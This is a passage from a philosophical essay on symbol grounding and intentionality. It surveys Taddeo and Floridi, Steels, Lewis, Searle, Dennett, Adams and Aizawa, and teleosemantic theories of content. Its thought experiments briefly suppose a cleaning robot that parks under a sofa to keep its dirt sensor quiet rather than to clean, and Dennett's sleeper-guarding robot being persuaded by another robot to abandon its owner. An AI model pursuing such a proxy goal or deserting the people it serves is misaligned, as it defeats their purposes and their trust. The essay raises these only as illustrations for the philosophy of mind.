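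This seems too strict. A low reward does not give a robot the thought that the floor is dirty. The engineers' choice of reward formula affects which behaviour survives training, but an animal's environment also affects which behaviour survives natural selection. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that they were asking whether a machine can ground its symbols autonomously, and that a machine shaped by someone else's formula has not done so. That is a reasonable use of "autonomously", but a robot that is not autonomous in this sense could still have states with content.

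Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They describe an imaginary robot called FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory and consists of two connected machines. The lower machine interacts with the environment. Each interaction e puts it into an internal state S = f(e), and similar actions put it into the same state. The upper machine reads these states more coarsely, so that a left turn of 32 degrees registers as a left turn. It picks an arbitrary symbol for the state and stores the two together. The symbol is g(S), or g(f(e)), and the upper machine produces it again whenever a similar state comes in. The symbol's meaning is the internal state and, through that state, the action.

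Taddeo and Floridi call this first step "teleologically free", meaning that purposes play no part in it. The symbol means the same whether FOTOC turned left to avoid an obstacle or for no reason at all. Purposes matter only later, when a population of such robots evolves. One robot's symbol then prompts another to open its mouth and feed, or to hide from a predator. The robots that respond appropriately are more likely to survive, and a shared vocabulary spreads.

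Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects that a system without goals isn't trying to do anything, so no result counts as success. If FOTOC has goals, Taddeo and Floridi have included what they meant to exclude. If it has none, it is no more an agent than a sunflower turning towards the sun, and Müller asks what would make the association between its states and its labels a symbol. Symbols have right and wrong uses, which he thinks requires some standard of success.

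Müller overstates what the Z condition bans. Taddeo and Floridi exclude semantic resources, but they say that goal-directed behaviour may evolve without them, as in sunflowers. They could therefore allow FOTOC the goals of a sunflower without breaking their own rule. Müller also reads their case against earlier robots as a complaint about built-in standards of success. This fits what they said about the fitness formula, but their stated objections to Kismet concerned the trainer's choice of words and the language abilities its designers had built in.

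Still, his objection counts against their account of what the symbols mean, because that account deliberately leaves out goals. They accept that an action gives the symbol its meaning even if FOTOC performs it incorrectly, so it is hard to see how the symbol could ever misrepresent anything. Errors become possible when the predators arrive, since a robot that opens its mouth at the signal for hiding may be eaten, but by then survival is acting as the goal.

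Müller's most important point for the circularity objection is that directedness is necessary but not sufficient for meaning. He holds that plants and protozoa have goals, and can succeed or fail at them, although they have no semantics. If he is right, premise 3 is false as a general claim, because some things are directed at outcomes without having content. Goals could then explain meaning without circularity. But a sunflower's goal doesn't give it any meanings, so anyone who starts from such goals has to say what else meaning requires.

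### Steels's robots

Some AI researchers think this debate is out of date. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) points out that in the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could already obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. He accepts that Shakey did not settle the matter, because its programmers had worked out in advance what "big" and "pyramid" would amount to for a robot. He is also not satisfied with systems that learn words from examples, because people choose the examples and supply the words. In his view, robots would have to establish their own links between symbols, concepts and objects.

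Steels claims that robots have now solved the grounding problem by playing language games. In his main example, a guessing game about colours, one agent names something it perceives and the other has to work out what the first one named. Over many rounds the agents develop a shared vocabulary. Steels treats their increasing success in the games as the objective test of whether they have solved the problem.

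Müller replies by asking to whom this counts as success, since the programmers defined success and chose settings that would lead to it. He grants that the robots partly model how language works, but adds that a model of lactation does not produce milk. The comparison is not decisive, because a computer model of addition does add, and using symbols might be more like addition than like lactation.

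His question is harder for Steels to answer because of Steels's own account of meaning. Steels writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, for example for survival or for keeping a job. The colours of mushrooms are meaningful to him if they help him avoid the poisonous ones. By this standard, the colour words mean something to the agents only if winning the game, or something that depends on winning it, matters to them. The experiments may show that machines can build a vocabulary without copying one from people, which was the question Steels thought remained open. But his account also requires the agents to have goals of their own, and rising scores do not show that they do.

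In a later survey, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi identified the largest remaining gap as the step from symbols tied directly to things to symbols related to one another. This problem concerns how rich a robot's language can become, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about the robot's goals.

### Which premise to give up

There are four main ways to resist the circularity objection, and they differ in which premise they reject.

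Theories based on functions reject premise 3, that being directed at an outcome is already a way of having content. A heart is for pumping blood without being about blood. If selection can give an inner state a function as it gave the heart one, the state's content might depend on its function rather than the reverse.

Interpretationists reject premise 2 if it means that having a goal requires an inner state with its own directedness. On their view, a robot has the goal of cleaning the floor if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that goal. We can therefore ascribe the goal without first explaining how an inner state comes to be directed at cleaning the floor. Critics ask where the interpreter's own beliefs and goals come from.

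Some philosophers reject premise 1 and say that content begins with something other than goals. It might begin with conscious experience, or it might be a basic feature of minds with no further explanation. These philosophers avoid the circle but accept the objector's conclusion that goals are not the ultimate ground of meaning.

The remaining reply rejects premise 4, that an account of meaning may mention goals only after explaining them separately. Its supporters agree that the two failing banks do not explain each other's safety. But it may be possible to explain beliefs and goals together, as a loan explains why one party is a creditor and the other a debtor.

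### Defining belief and desire together

The best-known method for doing this comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he argues that a mental state is by definition whatever has certain typical causes and effects, which make up its causal role. If physiologists discover that a neural state has the causal role of pain, it follows that pain is that neural state.

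Priya's thirst and her belief about the jug send her to the fridge only in combination, so a definition of the thirst has to mention beliefs and a definition of the belief has to mention desires. According to the philosophy and science series Closer To Truth, Lewis answered this difficulty by treating the whole of everyday psychology as an implicit theory that defines its mental terms together.

We can see how this works with a very small piece of everyday psychology:

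- Going without liquid makes Priya thirsty.
- If somebody fills the jug in front of her open eyes, she comes to believe that there is water in it.
- Her thirst and this belief together make her reach for the jug.
- Drinking ends her thirst.

The next step is to replace the words for mental states with variables. Let x stand for the belief and y for the thirst, and let T(x, y) be the claim that going without liquid causes y, that filling the jug in front of Priya's open eyes causes x, that x and y together cause her to reach for the jug, and that drinking ends y. The theory then says that exactly one pair of states fits this description:

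∃!⟨x, y⟩ T(x, y)

Priya's belief is the first member of the pair, and her thirst is the second. The description of each state mentions the other, but T contains no words for beliefs or desires. A scientist who had never heard of either could in principle find both by searching Priya's brain for two states with these causes and effects.

The method resembles solving simultaneous equations. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, each equation gives x only in terms of y, but together they determine that x is 7 and y is 3. We don't need to know one number before working out the other.

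This is why the definition is not viciously circular. The explanation isn't circular either, because the pattern of causes gives both states their roles at once, so neither needs the other to have its role first.

However, there have to be enough equations to determine a single solution. With only x + y = 10, there would be infinitely many. Whyte's two principles had the same problem, because they allowed Priya to be either thirsty and looking for water or hot and looking for cold air. Lewis's method does better if it uses a large theory with many causal claims, but more than one solution may remain. For example, if the cleaning robot parks under the low sofa, a desire for a quiet sensor and a true belief explain this just as well as a desire for a clean floor and a false belief.

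Finding a state also doesn't explain what it is about. When we replaced "the belief that there is water in the jug" with x, we removed the words "that there is water in the jug" as well as the word "belief". The scientist can find the state that filling the jug causes and that leads to reaching, but we still need a reason to think that having this role makes the state about water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis developed a detailed account of mental content that built on Donald Davidson's interpretationism. Joint definition removes the circle between beliefs and desires, but it explains what they are about only if a causal role is enough to give a state content, or if something else supplies the rest.

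### Goals that are too thin

Every reply that tries to keep goals as the source of meaning faces the same dilemma. If a goal is a represented aim, it already has content, so the explanation is circular. The reply therefore needs a kind of goal that we can describe without mentioning content, such as a function, a pattern in behaviour or a causal role. But a goal of this kind may not be enough to give anything meaning, as seems to be the case with the sunflower's.

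Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, makes this point against all attempts to explain intentionality in the terms of natural science. He distinguishes a weak sense of "represent" from a strong one. If a region of an animal's brain becomes active whenever a giraffe comes into view, scientists may find it useful to say that the region represents giraffes. In this weak sense, the label is a convenience, and nobody can be mistaken about what the region is "really" about. In the strong sense, there is a fact about what the region represents. Schweizer argues that an explanation based only on causes, evolutionary history and the like will account only for the weak sense, unless it assumes something intentional without saying so.

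Schweizer's main reason is that many different things in the world could produce the same inner state. If somebody swaps an object for an exact duplicate while Priya isn't looking, her sensory state stays the same, so nothing in that state determines which of the two objects it is about. This argument is persuasive if a state's content has to depend only on what is inside the system. Defenders of function-based theories usually deny that, since two identical states can have different histories. Schweizer also considers evolutionary history, but he says that criticizing such theories in detail is beyond the scope of his paper, so his general claim is more a challenge to them than a refutation.

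Schweizer thinks that nothing, including the human mind, has intentionality in the strong sense. If he is right, the dilemma disappears, because there is no strong meaning for goals to ground. But then there is also no independent fact about whether the robot's engineers wanted clean floors or quiet sensors.

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) applies a similar argument to LLMs. He uses "procedural intentionality" for the directedness of actions towards outcomes, which does not presuppose semantic content. Semantic intentionality belongs to states such as beliefs and judgements, which can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. Krzanowski argues that a system could have the procedural kind, and even be conscious, without having the semantic kind. So showing that an LLM pursues goals would not show that its words mean anything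 to it.

He illustrates this with a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs deliberately. An Egyptologist might read a message in the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier.

The example shows that having a goal does not give meaning to every symbol one produces. But it doesn't test what a thin goal can do, because the copier's goal isn't thin. The copier intends to reproduce certain shapes, and that intention already has content. The hieroglyphs do nothing for the copier that depends on what they stand for. Suppose the copier later works in a kitchen, learns from experience that jars with a certain sign contain salt, and starts putting the sign on other jars of salt. The sign would now help the copier find salt, and putting it on a jar of sugar would be a mistake. Someone who thinks symbols get their meaning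 from the goals they serve would expect the sign to be meaningless when it is only copied and meaningful when it is used to label salt.

Krzanowski has a separate reason for doubting that LLMs mean anything. He sees nothing in training a model to predict tokens that would commit it to the truth of what it produces. But he says that in describing the training objective this way he is not denying that models have representational structure, and he allows that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could in principle produce standards of correctness. His argument therefore leaves open whether a model could acquire such standards while being trained for something else.

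The example of the copier in the kitchen relies on thick goals, such as wanting salt, so a defender of thin goals needs a case without desires. One candidate is a hypothetical plant in which a chemical signal closes the leaves before a frost. The signal has persisted over generations because plants that closed their leaves in time survived. If it occurs on a mild night, it has gone wrong by the standard of its function. Unlike the sunflower example, this one includes an inner state that can occur at the wrong time. But a heart can also malfunction without misrepresenting anything, so the defender still has to show that the plant's signal misrepresents the weather.

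## Original, intrinsic and derived intentionality

A road sign with a deer on it is about deer because people use it to warn drivers. Its intentionality is derived, meaning it comes from the intentionality of something else. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that not all intentionality can be derived. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of somebody's mind, quotes his comparison with photocopying. People can copy a copy, but the first copy must have been made from an original.

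If Haugeland is right, the regress of goals has to stop at something with intentionality of its own. Intentionality of its own can mean either of two properties, and an AI system might have one without the other.

### Where it came from and what it depends on

Intentionality is original if no other intentionality brought it about, and intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The two properties are easy to confuse because the road sign's intentionality has neither. But knowing that people brought something about doesn't tell us whether it still depends on them. People make both canals and banknotes on purpose, yet a canal holds water whatever anyone thinks of it, while a banknote becomes worthless if everyone stops accepting it.

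Van Moer (2006), in *The intentionality of formal systems*, complains that many philosophers mix up original and intrinsic intentionality and that the literature contains no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality". He thinks such misunderstandings have obscured the long dispute between Searle and the philosopher Daniel Dennett over whether anything has it. With the definitions above, there are four possible combinations:

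| | Does not depend on interpretation | Depends on interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other intentionality brought it about | A fox's desire for a hare, on the everyday view | The same desire, if interpretationism is true |
| Other intentionality brought it about | A manufactured conscious robot's sight of a bolt | A road sign's warning about deer |

Nobody designed the fox, and most people would say that it wants the hare whether or not anyone is watching.

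The conscious robot comes from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagines engineers who know enough about the electrochemistry of human consciousness to build slightly conscious robots for a production line, and he finds nothing incoherent in the idea. If one of these robots sees a bolt, the experience exists because the engineers wanted it to, but the experience is about the bolt regardless of what they think.

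If interpretationists are right, the fox's desire fits the remaining case, because it depends on the best interpretation of the fox's behaviour but no other intentionality produced it. This works only if nobody needs to have actually made that interpretation. If a naturalist had to interpret the fox before it could want anything, its desire would be derived from the naturalist's intentionality.

Van Moer adds that intentionality can be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. The cleaning robot's map might be an example. An owner types "kitchen" over one area, and the robot marks some squares there as dirty. The label means the kitchen only because the owner uses it that way, but the robot's own use of the marks might be enough to make them about dirt.

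### Searle on people, lawns and French

Searle introduces his version of the distinction with three sentences:

1. "I am now thirsty."
2. "My lawn is thirsty."
3. "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'."

Someone who truthfully says they are thirsty has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality and regards it as part of the biology of humans and some other animals. People may call a dry lawn thirsty, but it is only in a situation in which a person would be thirsty. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all. A French sentence about being thirsty does have meaning, but its intentionality is derived, because the words get their meaning from French speakers and could have meant something else or nothing.

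Searle stipulates that intrinsic intentionality is the real thing, as opposed to the as-if and derived kinds. He sets aside another common use of "intrinsic", to mean "not relational". In that sense, the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth.

He defends the distinction by arguing that denying it leads to absurdity. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and calculated its route with the formula S = ½gt². If behaving as if one had a desire is the same as having one, then the stone has a desire, and so does everything else that obeys a law of nature.

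This shows that there must be a line between real and as-if desires, but not where it falls. One could say that the stone has only as-if desires because a table is enough to stop it, while the cleaning robot has real ones because it drives round chairs. Searle would say that this puts the line in the wrong place, because he holds that we can fully understand other mental notions, including intentionality, only through their relation to consciousness.

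On Searle's account, then, computers have no intrinsic intentionality. When we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, we are speaking figuratively, as we do about the lawn. The symbols in a program are more like the French sentence, because people gave them their meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle repeats his conclusion from the Chinese Room that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind.

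He later claimed that even the formal symbols exist only for an observer. A chip has voltages, and somebody has to decide that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low one as 0. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, criticises the terms of this argument but agrees that a device is a digital computer because someone has assigned labels to its internal states. In his view, such a device literally computes, but computing is not intrinsic to it.

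Even if we accept all this, the case of the cleaning robot remains open. If the engineers swapped the labels 1 and 0 in their documentation, the robot would still turn towards the dirt. Its wiring, motors and history in the training rooms do not depend on how anyone labels its voltages, and might give its states content even if the program cannot.

Searle's evidence about other minds leaves room for doubt too. He is convinced that his dog is conscious because it behaves appropriately and its eyes, ears and skin are enough like his own to suggest that similar causes are having similar effects. But he calls this a sufficient condition for ascribing mental states, not a necessary one. He is quite confident that his computer is unconscious, but says he cannot prove it. His argument is therefore much stronger against programs considered on their own than against a whole machine.

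### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett, who had been arguing with Searle since 1980, replied that people are in the same position as their machines. His first example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q, which we might take to mean "this is a US quarter". Sometimes it accepts a worthless metal slug, and we say it has made a mistake. But it counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because of the purposes of the people who build and use it, not because of anything in its mechanism.

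Somebody then ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama issued quarter-balboas that American mints had struck from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines couldn't tell the two apart. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the machine into the same physical state as a US quarter does, but in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

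Dennett thinks the meaning of the machine's state when it accepts its first balboa depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, it has correctly detected one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may soon put the machine to use.

Dennett expected Searle and the other defenders of intrinsic intentionality to accept all this, because they think a vending machine has only derived intentionality. Unlike them, he applied the same reasoning to human beings. He imagines that Jones, who has seen many horses, wakes up on a planet that has "schmorses" instead, which only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. Defenders of intrinsic intentionality think that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes it is a horse or correctly believes it is a schmorse,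 even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need not be such a fact.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

In Dennett's other thought experiment, someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four centuries, and a fixed building could not move out of the way if someone decided to run a motorway through it. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

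The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans, because its owner won't be awake to help. Other sleepers may have similar robots, so it also has to compete or ally with them. It works out subsidiary goals for itself, some of which may occupy it for a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its owner.

If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, this robot derives all its intentionality from its job of protecting the sleeper, however cleverly it plans. Dennett replies that we are in the same situation. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built for their genes. People can ignore the interests of their genes, much as the robot can abandon the sleeper, but they exist because their ancestors preserved those genes. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too,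 and it derives from natural selection.

The obvious objection is that we cannot derive our intentionality from natural selection, because it has none. Genes have no intelligence, and selection has no foresight. Dennett agrees that selection represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they circulate blood and not because of their rhythm. He regards this as an advantage, because the regress then ends in a process that has reasons without representing them. In his view, if anything deserves to be called an original source of intentionality, natural selection does.

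Dennett mentions that "original" and "intrinsic" might not mean the same thing, but he calls the property he attacks "original intentionality" throughout. The distinction matters because his argument from the sleeper's robot is about origins. It might show that natural selection produced our intentionality and still leave open whether our thoughts depend on anyone's interpretation. Similarly, the fact that Searle's conscious robots were manufactured leaves open whether their thoughts depend on anyone's interpretation.

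The vending machine comes closer to showing that content depends on interpretation, because the meaning of its state changes while the state stays physically the same. But Searle's remark about the moon suggests a reply. Being a satellite depends on something outside the moon, yet the moon was a satellite before anyone thought so. The content of human thoughts might similarly depend on evolutionary history without depending on an interpreter.

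Dennett therefore needs a further claim, that where we can defend more than one account of an item's function, there is no fact about its function, and so none about what it means. He denies, for example, that there is a deeper fact about whether the panda's "thumb", which developed from a wrist bone, is really a thumb or a wrist bone. The claim is plausible for some borderline cases. But Dennett's own remark about hearts implies that other cases are clear, and he would need another argument to show that the clear cases also depend on how we interpret them.

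### Adams and Aizawa's reply

Dennett repeated the argument in an essay called "The Myth of Original Intentionality". Adams and Aizawa (2005), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, find four claims in it:

1. Humans lack original intentionality.
2. Humans have only derived intentionality.
3. The line between original and derived intentionality is not a real one.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

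They argue that Dennett fails to establish any of these claims for the contents of thoughts.

Their answer to claims 1 and 2 relies on a distinction that Fred Adams explained in a comment on the 2009 blog post. A content is causally derived if some process produced it. It is semantically derived if someone who already has that content intentionally imposes it on a symbol. Natural selection produced the first mind but had no thoughts to impose on it. Adams and Aizawa allow that human development may produce some innate knowledge, but point out that this knowledge would not consist of representations that genes use.

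Dennett accepts that natural selection represents nothing, so the two sides differ partly over the word "derived". Still, Adams and Aizawa seem right about the sense that matters for Haugeland's regress. Haugeland wrote, in a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the blog post, that intentionality is original unless it derives from that of something else "with the same content". A photocopy is derived in this sense, because it needs an earlier page with the same picture on it. But nobody thinks that genes or natural selection had a belief about horses before Jones did.

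Against claim 3, Adams and Aizawa distinguish what content a representation has from what gives it that content. A thought and a sentence on paper can both have the content that the cat is hungry. Aizawa (2011) explains in *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* that derived and non-derived content differ only in what gives the representation its content. The sentence has its content because of conventions that people adopted, and the thought has the same content for some other reason.

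Dennett could accept both questions and still say the answer to the second is much the same for the thought and the sentence, because each gets its meaning from its role in some larger scheme of purposes. To rule this out, Adams and Aizawa need to say how else a thought gets its meaning. Menary (2010) calls the absence of a naturalistic theory here a "glaring hole" in their position. In his comment, Adams points to the theories of Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, which explain the content of inner symbols by their causal and informational connections with things in the world, without appealing to anyone else's thoughts. But Dennett had argued that neither theory could explain why a symbol means "horse" and not "horse or anything that looks like one", so the gap remains.

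Claim 4 is the hardest to defend. If Adams and Aizawa are wrong about thoughts, and people had a meaningful language first and got the contents of their thoughts from it, then the language would have non-derived content, which claim 4 says cannot exist. Adams and Aizawa also press the case of a lone thinker, who has nobody else to supply meaning. Dennett's suggestion that natural selection might count as the original source is also hard to reconcile with claim 4.

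### Content from experience

Some philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel, and Angela Mendelovici, think that conscious experience has the kind of intentionality that needs no other source. They hold that intentionality comes fundamentally from phenomenal character, or what it is like to have an experience.

In *Troubles with Phenomenal Intentionality*, Voltolini rejects the view but gives an example that makes it attractive. A square standing on one corner can look like a diamond or like a tilted square. When a viewer switches from one to the other, her experience and how it represents the figure both change, although the figure on the page stays the same. The figure can look like a diamond to her without anyone first interpreting her experience, so the regress seems to stop there.

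Pautz provides another motive with an imaginary creature called Karl. Every object on Karl's planet has either a black surface with a red object sealed inside or a white surface with a green object sealed inside, and a chemical process keeps the colours paired this way. Karl's brain state when he looks at a black object therefore correlates with red as reliably as with black. A theory that explains his experience by what his brain states track cannot easily settle which colour he experiences. The same problem arises for the cleaning robot's dirt signal. If we start with the experience, we can say that Karl sees black because that is how things look to him.

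Starting with experience could also help with desires. Priya's walk to the fridge fits both a desire for a drink and a desire for cold air, but being thirsty doesn't feel like being hot. If the feeling determines what she wants, we don't need to know her beliefs first. However, many goals have no such feeling. A woman saving for a house still has that goal while asleep. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality must either explain how such goals get their content from experiences, perhaps those the woman would have if she thought about the house, or deny that the goals have content in the full sense.

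On this view, a system that experiences nothing has no intentionality of its own. The robot's states could still have derived content, because people can use them as signs, and the robot could still behave as if it wanted a clean floor. But no improvement in its behaviour would give it a real aim. The view leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, and so whether one could have goals. But consciousness alone would not give the robot the goal of a clean floor. If it experienced only a faint hum, that experience would have to be somehow connected to clean floors before it could make the robot want them.

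Voltolini's main objection is that phenomenal character seems to be the wrong kind of thing to explain content. It is how an experience feels, and it isn't clear why a feeling should be about anything. One reply he considers is that only some phenomenal character produces intentionality, and that the character of moods, for example, does not. Mendelovici gives a more radical reply, denying that intentionality is, properly speaking, the property of having a content, although that is how we first pick it out. Voltolini answers that we can correct a first description only if we have some other way to identify the thing described. If we pick out someone at a party as the man drinking a martini, and his glass turns out to contain water, we can still point at him. But we cannot point at intentionality, so he thinks that if we give up the idea that it involves having a content, we no longer know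 what we are discussing.

Voltolini also argues that experiences differ too much from one another. Imagining a man and seeing one feel quite different, yet he thinks both states have exactly the same property of being "of" something. Kriegel can reply that there are several kinds of intentionality, just as raspberries and strawberries are both kinds of berry. This reply seems adequate, because we can say that both states are of a man without deciding whether "of" picks out one property or a family of them.

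Voltolini also objects that if intentionality is a relation between a mental state and its content, experience might determine the content without determining the relation. Similarly, the shapes in a painting may make it harmonious without making anyone appreciate its harmony. Defenders can avoid this objection by denying that intentionality is a relation, as Kriegel does. He treats being directed at something as a non-relational property of a state, more like being warm than being next to something.

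But if content depends only on what an experience is like, it can do little to pick out specific things in the world. A horse and a schmorse look the same to Jones, so his experience does not determine which animal he is thinking about. A conscious cleaning robot's goal could raise a similar problem. If the robot experienced a clean floor and a perfectly disguised dirty one in the same way, something besides its experience would have to determine which one it wanted.

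### A goal that engineers produced

If the actual cleaning robot has a goal, it has one because its engineers wanted clean floors and set up the training that produced its behaviour. The goal is not original, since their intentions helped bring it about, but very little follows from this. When a couple decide to have a child, their intentions help bring about everything the child later wants, yet nobody concludes that the child's thirst depends on how the parents interpret it.

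Haugeland's narrower definition might even count some trained goals as original. The robot may have come to pursue a feature of rooms that the engineers never thought of. They would then have caused the goal, but they would have had no thought with the same content to pass on.

Whether the goal is intrinsic is a separate question. The meaning of the robot's green light is derived, since it would mean "battery full" if the company printed a new manual and all its customers came to read the light that way. The robot's learned settings are different, because nobody assigned a meaning to each of them and the engineers may not know what most of them do. Adams says that a machine with a mind would need symbols that mean something to it because of its own interactions with its environment. The robot did at least have such interactions during training, so the fact that it was designed does not rule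 out an intrinsic goal. Dretske made a similar concession about the sleeper's robot when he told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when it was first made.

We can repeat the Panama experiment with the cleaning robot. Suppose a laboratory buys it because it is good at finding places where dirt sensors fail. When it parks under the low sofa, it now does what its owners want. Its job has changed, as the vending machine's did, but its settings and the training that produced them are the same. If it aimed at a clean floor the day before the sale, it is hard to see how the sale could have given it a different aim. Anyone who agrees is treating the learned goal as intrinsic although it is not original.

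Dennett could answer that there was no fact about the robot's aim before the sale either, only an interpretation that worked well in ordinary rooms. Refuting him would require something in the robot or its history that gave it one aim rather than the other, regardless of how anyone interpreted it. A function might do this, if functions do not also depend on interpreters.

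## Functions: goals that presuppose no meaning

With every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping is the heart's function. According to the selected-effect account, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured items of its type. Pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which is part of the reason their descendants have hearts, whereas the noise merely accompanied the pumping.

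In an early version from the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X being there and X is there because it results in Z. This definition counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Suppose a man grips a pole, the grip causes a current to run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it results in the current, but conducting electricity isn't its function. In 1991 Karen Neander avoided such cases by defining functions in terms of natural selection. In her definition, an organ's function is what organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the underlying genes.

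An organ's function comes from the history of its type, so a particular organ can have a function it cannot perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if internal damage stops it from secreting any. This is harder to explain on the main rival account, which defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to some activity of the larger system. Joe's gland contributes nothing, so it would seem to have no function to fail at. Selection can also stop supporting a function. An emu's wings descend from limbs that selection favoured for flight, but they no longer have that function, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

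A heart is supposed to pump blood even though nobody ever wanted it to. Dennett may be right that some items have no definite function, but whether pumping blood kept ancestral animals alive does not depend on how anyone interprets the heart. The functions of tools do depend on people's intentions, so a theory that explains intentions by functions cannot start from the functions of tools.

Even the biological case may be circular. If something counts as a heart because of its function, and gets its function from the history of hearts, we seem to need its function to classify it as a heart, and that classification to find its function. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered that we can follow a line of organs from parent to offspring and divide it wherever selection for pumping starts or stops. Neither step requires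 us to know already what any of the organs is for.

### From functions to content

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by functions. A heart has a function without being about anything, so these theories have to add a further condition for content, and they disagree about what it is.

These theories explain error in the same way. On the simplest causal theory, an inner state represents whatever causes it. If a small fox causes the state that cats usually cause in Joan, the state must then represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. If the state has a function, we can say that it is supposed to occur when there is a cat, even if other things sometimes cause it.

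Fred Dretske combined functions with information. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains, so it cannot indicate falsely. But it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. He was especially interested in functions that an animal acquires by learning. Suppose that a rat goes into a certain inner state when there is food behind a flap, and that pushing the flap in that state gets it fed. Conditioning strengthens the link between the state and the push because the state indicated food. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating food, without anyone first having to give the rat a thought about food. If the state later occurs when there is no food behind the flap, it misrepresents.

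In Ruth Millikan's account, a producer makes a representation and a consumer responds to it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, and otherwise wasted energy. The splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time. More exactly, the content is the condition that had to hold for consumers to do their job in the way that led to their selection. This condition need not hold often. Most splashes could be false alarms, provided the true ones saved enough beavers.

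The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements. Selection can favour a general rule for signalling rather than each signal separately. Honeybees, for example, dance to show other bees where to find nectar, and the direction and length of one part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. Because selection favoured this rule, a dance that no bee has performed before can still have content.

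Neander starts from what causes a representation. If selection favoured a visual system partly because it responded to red things by going into a certain state, that state represents red. Her theory and Millikan's can therefore disagree about the same animal. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a new brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

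On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf around, because their absence is what made climbing useful. On Neander's, it means that something is red, because the kimu have never been able to respond to the absence of snorf. Pietroski pointed out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to them. Millikan accepts what her theory implies, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a better reason for climbing need not be the kimu's own reason, and a wish to avoid snorf does not explain why they walk to the flag unless we add that they mistake it for a sign of safety. The cleaning robot raises the same difficulty, with the clean floor in place of the snorf-free hill.

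These theories mostly concern states that resemble beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. David Papineau begins with desires. In his view, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning the effect for which past selection favoured that type of desire. This selection may be natural selection or an individual's own learning. Priya's thirst is a desire for a drink because states of that type led her ancestors to drink, and drinking kept them alive. With this independent account of what she wants, Papineau can use success semantics to find the content of her belief about the jug.

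The obvious counterexamples are desires that could not have such a history. John may want to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which nobody has wanted before. Someone else may want sunny weather, even though the desire cannot affect the weather. Papineau could reply that once some basic desires and beliefs have content, so do the concepts that make them up, and people can combine those concepts into new desires. Whyte needed a similar step to explain the desire to be cremated. The reply is reasonable in outline, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone still has to work it out in detail.

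### Whether the denial works

Teleosemantics rejects premise 3 of the circularity objection, the claim that being directed at an outcome is already a way of having content. We can say, without mentioning content, that selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. A theorist can then keep premise 1 and say that symbols get their meaning from goals, as long as the most basic goals are functions.

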